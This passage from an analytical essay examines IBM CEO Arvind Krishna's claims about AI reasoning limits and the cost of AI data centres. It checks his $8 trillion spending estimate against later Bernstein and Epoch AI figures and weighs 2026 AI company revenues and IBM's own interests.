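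The Poincaré case is less clear. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, December 2026) reported that the main result has a proof in Lean. The proof establishes that the result is correct, but not whether the model used Lean while searching for it, as some systems do. Belle and Marcus describe AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, as a language model feeding a search through formal proofs that Lean verifies. A company can also use a checker during training by rewarding the model for proofs that pass. Both December results came from internal models, so outsiders cannot determine how much of the models' skill came from such training.

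Krishna's argument has a problem whether or not the checker was essential. If it was, companies had already connected a deterministic part to language models by October 2025, at least for mathematics. Otherwise, a largely statistical system can do mathematics at the highest level without the checker.

His argument is stronger for knowledge of nature than for mathematics, because reasoning alone can settle a mathematical question but can't establish how fast a new alloy corrodes. Someone has to measure the corrosion or run a good enough simulation, and quantum computers may one day help with the simulation. But human scientists face the same constraint, so an AI that can request an experiment and interpret the result is no worse off than they are.

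### Reliability

Recent evidence gives more support to Krishna's complaint about reliability. AI models showed consistent weaknesses on *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of seven kinds of visual task that people find easy. The test excludes ambiguous questions and uses verified answers, so an error is more likely to mean that a model misread the picture than that it misunderstood the task. Hard knowledge would not help a model that has misread a picture, so these failures fit LeCun's diagnosis better than Krishna's.

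Small error rates compound in long tasks. If a job has 20 steps, a model gets each one right 97 percent of the time, and nothing catches its mistakes, the whole job will succeed only about 54 percent of the time.

Operating a computer takes many such steps, and models are still far from perfect at it. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent at roughly 75 minutes. Some of the remaining failures may come from missing facts, which a database could supply. Others may come from misreading the screen or choosing a poor next step, which neither a database nor a solver would obviously fix.

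## The argument about data center spending, and IBM's own interests

Just before he gave Patel his odds on AGI, Krishna worked out what the announced data centers would cost. He used that week's prices because "anything in the future is speculative." In The Verge's transcript, the calculation has four steps:

1. Filling a data center that draws one gigawatt of power costs about $80 billion.
2. A company that commits to 20 to 30 gigawatts will spend $1.5 trillion.
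3. The companies chasing AGI have announced about 100 gigawatts, which comes to $8 trillion.
4. Spending $8 trillion requires roughly $800 billion of profit "just to pay for the interest."

One gigawatt can power roughly 750,000 American homes, according to The Decoder. Goldman Sachs estimated in 2025 that all the world's data centers drew about 55 gigawatts and that AI used 14 percent of that power, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. The capacity in the announcements Krishna counted was therefore about 13 times what AI was using.

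### Checking the sum

The second step contains a slip, because 20 to 30 gigawatts at $80 billion per gigawatt would cost $1.6 trillion to $2.4 trillion, not $1.5 trillion. His figure would be right for 30 gigawatts at $50 billion per gigawatt, and $50 billion is closer to most other estimates at the time.

The research firm Bernstein put the cost of a gigawatt of data center capacity at about $35 billion in late 2025, well below the $50 billion to $60 billion Nvidia had given investors, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimated $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, or around $30 billion if the gigawatt also has to run the cooling, because that leaves power for fewer servers.

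In June 2026, Bernstein estimated that a one-gigawatt data center using Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips, would cost $47 billion, mainly because memory had become so expensive, according to 卜's *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*. By October, Bernstein expected cheaper memory and had lowered its estimate to between $34.6 billion and $39.5 billion, depending on the chips, according to 金融界's *伯恩斯坦：1GW数据中心资本开支约346亿至395亿美元* (2026).

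| Estimate | Cost per gigawatt | Cost of 100 gigawatts | 10 percent of that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krishna, October 2025 | $80 billion | $8 trillion | $800 billion |
| Nvidia, 2025 | $50–60 billion | $5–6 trillion | $500–600 billion |
| Epoch AI, November 2025 | $44 billion | $4.4 trillion | $440 billion |
| Bernstein, June 2026 | $47 billion | $4.7 trillion | $470 billion |
| Bernstein, October 2026 | $35–40 billion | $3.5–4 trillion | $350–400 billion |

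Prickett Morgan had also heard $50 billion and suggested that Krishna's figure might include power over the life of the chips. But electricity is too cheap to explain the gap. Bernstein put it at $1.3 billion a year for one gigawatt, even at a fairly high price, so five years would add only $6.5 billion. On Hacker News, kenjackson reached a total close to Krishna's, calculating $30 billion for the chips alone and about $77 billion in total after seeing a breakdown of the other costs.

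The $800 billion implies a rate of 10 percent, which is high for interest. Meta paid 7.5 percent on bonds for a data center in west Texas, and the largest technology companies can pay for much of their building from earnings, without owing interest. But their shareholders still expect a return, and 10 percent a year is reasonable for a risky project.

Krishna left the cost of replacing equipment out of the total, although he said a company has to throw the equipment away after five years and refill the data center. Taken literally, this would add $1.6 trillion a year to the $800 billion. But earlier in the interview, when Patel complained that none of the spending would last, Krishna answered that the buildings, power plants and networks would survive and that companies would only "throw away a little piece". Servers and other computing hardware make up about two-thirds of the cost in both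 Epoch AI's estimate and Bernstein's from June. Replacing that share every five years would add about $1.1 trillion a year at Krishna's prices.

A later model from Epoch AI puts the full cost of a typical one-gigawatt data center at $8.5 billion a year, including electricity, staff, taxes, replacement equipment and a return on the capital. The annual cost rises to about $13 billion if the computing hardware lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. For 100 gigawatts, the central estimate is $850 billion a year, close to Krishna's $800 billion. He overstated the price of a gigawatt and left out replacement equipment, and the two errors nearly cancel. But Krishna was calling for $800 billion in profit, which is much harder to reach than Epoch AI's figure, the revenue needed to cover all the costs.

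Krishna also told Patel that computing could become far cheaper. He expected gains of up to tenfold each from better chips, new designs and more efficient software, or a thousandfold altogether. If companies achieved only the square root of that within five years, he said, computing would still be about 30 times cheaper. A company could then replace $30 billion of computing power for $1 billion. But its competitors could do the same and undercut anyone still paying off the old chips, making the original spending harder to recoup.

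Rental prices for the chips have so far risen rather than fallen. Krishna told Masters of Scale in June 2026 that the hourly price had doubled in six months, which benefits anyone who already owns the chips.

### What AGI would have to earn

Patel had suggested that the spending might not be worthwhile without AGI. If the data centers earn nothing unless current technology reaches AGI, then at Krishna's upper figure of 1 percent, AGI would have to earn $80 trillion a year for the expected profit to reach $800 billion. The $80 trillion is well over half of the world's annual economic output. At a 50 percent chance, AGI would have to earn $1.6 trillion a year.

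AI companies already have many paying customers, and any profit they make without AGI reduces the amount AGI has to contribute.

| Yearly profit without AGI | Extra profit needed from AGI at 1 percent odds | At 50 percent odds |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $80 trillion | $1.6 trillion |
| $400 billion | $40 trillion | $800 billion |
| $700 billion | $10 trillion | $200 billion |
| $800 billion | $0 | $0 |

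Krishna's 1 percent doesn't quite measure an investor's odds, because it covers only AGI from current technology, and a data center could also run whatever technology comes next. On the other hand, his estimate has no deadline, and AGI in 2040 would come too late to pay for chips bought in 2026.

Expected profit also matters little to a lender, who earns the same interest however much the borrower earns from AGI and may not be repaid if the bet fails. This helps explain why Krishna thought shareholders would get a return overall but some of the debt would not.

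His claim about AGI could therefore be true without his claim about spending, and vice versa. Several companies could reach AGI at about the same time, and competition could remove most of their profit. AI could also stay well short of AGI and still do enough programming and customer service to keep the data centers busy. Krishna predicted trillions of dollars of productivity for businesses but didn't explain why so little of it would reach the companies that own the data centers.

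### Replies to the sum

Patel countered that Sam Altman "seems to think he can get both the CapEx and the return." Krishna attributed this to Altman's belief that a single company will win. One winner would not earn a return on the whole $8 trillion, but Altman needs a return only on his own company's spending. At Krishna's prices, a company with 25 gigawatts would have spent $2 trillion and would need $200 billion in annual profit, which is conceivable if it had the entire market to itself.

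Altman hopes to go well beyond 25 gigawatts and has said he would eventually like to add one gigawatt a week, according to *Data-Center Buildout Goes Big*. That would cost about $2 trillion a year even at $40 billion per gigawatt. The article also cites a projection by the consultancy McKinsey that meeting demand for AI processing could cost $5.2 trillion by 2030, roughly the price of Krishna's 100 gigawatts using Nvidia's figures.

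The Poppastring blogger accepted Krishna's calculation and compared the $800 billion with the 2024 profits of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and Apple, which he put at about $394 billion combined. He thought this made the challenge "effectively insurmountable". The comparison shows the scale of the challenge, but a year's profit from existing products does not limit what new ones can earn.

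### Spending and revenue by late 2026

The companies have kept spending. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had $413 billion of capital expenditure in 2025, according to Quartz. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) calculates that they spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone and expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the full year. TrendForce, an analyst firm that also counts Oracle and four Chinese companies, forecast $957 billion for 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion for 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Some of this money pays for things other than data centers, such as Amazon's warehouses, but at the 2027 rate total spending would pass $8 trillion in a little over five years.

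Companies announce data center capacity faster than they can build it. OpenAI had signed contracts for 10 gigawatts in the United States by the end of April 2026, a goal it had set for 2029, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026). It had also paused a project in Britain and dropped a site in Norway, The Decoder reported. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, talks of tens of gigawatts this decade, but the first two gigawatts at its Hyperion site in Louisiana are due by 2030. Still, according to 董, in *鸿海董事长：每1GW Vera Rubin数据中心，资本开支高达470亿美元*, the chairman of Foxconn, which assembles AI servers, cited a forecast that the world would need 106 gigawatts of additional data center power between 2025 and 2030, which is close to Krishna's 100.

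Revenue has grown quickly but unevenly. OpenAI ended November with $50 billion in annualized revenue, about the same as two months earlier and 20 percent less than it had hoped, according to Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026). It had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the previous quarter. Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026) linked the stall to the reception of OpenAI's newest model.

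Anthropic is much closer to breaking even. It had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). But it has also committed to spending $895.4 billion on computing, about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

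Epoch AI's yearly cost gives a rough idea of how much more revenue the two companies need. OpenAI's 10 gigawatts would cost about $85 billion a year once they were all running, $35 billion more than its current revenue. Anthropic's revenue, $68 billion a year at the third-quarter rate, would pay for eight gigawatts if it had no other expenses. Both companies need to grow a lot, though neither needs AGI to do so. In October, Alphabet and Microsoft also reported strong cloud growth driven by demand for AI (Miller, 2026, *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*). AI companies are big cloud customers, so adding the cloud revenue to theirs would count some of the money twice.

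Krishna's warning about debt looks better supported than his claim about the total. The big cloud companies' lease obligations had passed $850 billion by mid-2026, according to Data Center World's *Data Center Digest*, and they owe the rent whether or not they find customers. Investors have also become choosier. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November by selling shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, while OpenAI struggled to complete a $20 billion funding round, Landymore reported. Share prices across the AI industry fell sharply that autumn, partly because investors doubted the returns.

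### Krishna's later statements

Krishna updated his calculation in the June interview with Masters of Scale, this time counting 125 gigawatts of "verbal promises" for the next two to three years, at a total cost of $8 trillion to $12 trillion. He said this would require close to $1 trillion of profit, which in the best case would take $4 trillion of additional revenue. "Where exactly is that going to come from?" he asked. At Bernstein's price per gigawatt that month, 125 gigawatts would have cost $5.9 trillion.

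He still expected things to work out well for at least half of the companies. But he thought there was room for perhaps three or four of the dozen foundation models that companies were building, since customers would soon be able to switch between them at little cost. He also claimed that everyone in tech was losing money on AI, but Anthropic made its operating profit in that same quarter.

Krishna's November article for Fortune was about what customers pay to use AI. He wrote that in 2026, for the first time, the world would spend more on running AI systems than on training them. AI agents read roughly 600 words for every word they write, and most of what they read is text they have read before. IBM got seven times as much work out of the same hardware by storing what the AI had already read and making other optimizations.

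In one IBM test, an open model sped up a chip design task 52-fold for $26, while a leading proprietary model sped it up 204-fold for $299. Krishna recommended the cheap model for early ideas and the expensive one for the final design. Savings like these could leave data centers half empty or make AI cheap enough that companies use far more of it. Krishna seems to expect heavier use, since he urged companies not to ration AI.

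He did not expect the spending to stop soon either. When Jensen Huang briefly left Nvidia that month, Krishna said the departure might cause a small slowdown but would not affect the AI investment cycle, according to Business Today's *Jensen Huang’s departure from Nvidia may cause a ‘minor slowdown’* (2026).

### IBM's interests

Prickett Morgan suggested that Krishna might have "a bad case of sour grapes" because Nvidia rather than IBM dominates AI hardware. He also offered a kinder explanation, that Krishna was "the adult in the room" who knew what large companies need.

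Krishna's views do suit IBM's products. He says most companies use models that are too big for the job, and IBM sells small ones, which he says cost a hundredth as much to run. He says companies should be able to run AI on their own machines and on several clouds, and IBM sells the software for that. Fortune disclosed this above his November article. At SXSW, he said he expected AI and quantum computing to reach AGI together, and IBM is investing $10 billion in a quantum computer.

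AI spending elsewhere can hurt IBM directly. Its shares fell 13 percent in February 2026 after Anthropic announced that its AI could help companies modernize software written in COBOL, an old programming language that many IBM mainframes still run. Sataua (2026) reported in *‘We did not adapt and move quickly enough’* that the shares fell 25 percent in July, the worst one-day drop in the company's history. Krishna had told investors that customers were putting off IBM projects to buy servers, storage and memory for AI. He had expected some disruption, but he wrote that "what played out was worse than our expectations," according to Prokerala's *IBM CEO admits AI infrastructure spending hit harder than expected*.

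Krishna insisted that customers had only deferred the deals, but he cut more than $600 million from IBM's expected revenue growth for the year (Millward, 2026, *IBM CEO Krishna*). He also said that reports about the security capabilities of an Anthropic model had "distracted" customers (Millward, 2026, *IBM CEO’s Letter To Investors Spoke To Deeply Held Leadership Principle*). So he had underestimated the demand for AI hardware, at least in the short run, though this doesn't show that the buyers will earn a return on the hardware.

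Krishna also judges quantum computing more generously than AI. He told Patel that consultants expected it to create $400 billion to $700 billion of value a year early on, with technology companies keeping 20 to 30 percent, or $80 billion to $210 billion. That forecast is at least as speculative as the future AI revenue he left out of his calculation. The stakes are very different, though, because IBM can survive losing $10 billion, about a tenth of a percent of $8 trillion.

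Watson is weaker evidence about Krishna's judgment than his critics suppose. He had admitted mistakes on the podcast, and in the June interview he added that IBM had tried to sell to doctors, whom it did not know. These are all business mistakes, and he told Patel that the technology itself had been right. The experience may have made him wary of grand promises, but it gave him no special evidence about the limits of LLMs.

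The people who disagree with Krishna have financial interests too. Altman and Amodei raise money from investors who hope for AGI, and Huang sells AI chips. Dismissing claims about AI because of financial interests would mean dismissing those of nearly everyone who runs a large technology company.

Krishna's interests matter more in judging his AGI estimate than his spending calculation. Anyone can redo the calculation with Bernstein's or Epoch AI's figure in place of his $80 billion and see how the result changes. But he never showed how he arrived at 0 to 1 percent, so a listener has to rely on his judgment, and it is reasonable to trust that judgment a little less because IBM stands to gain from the answer.
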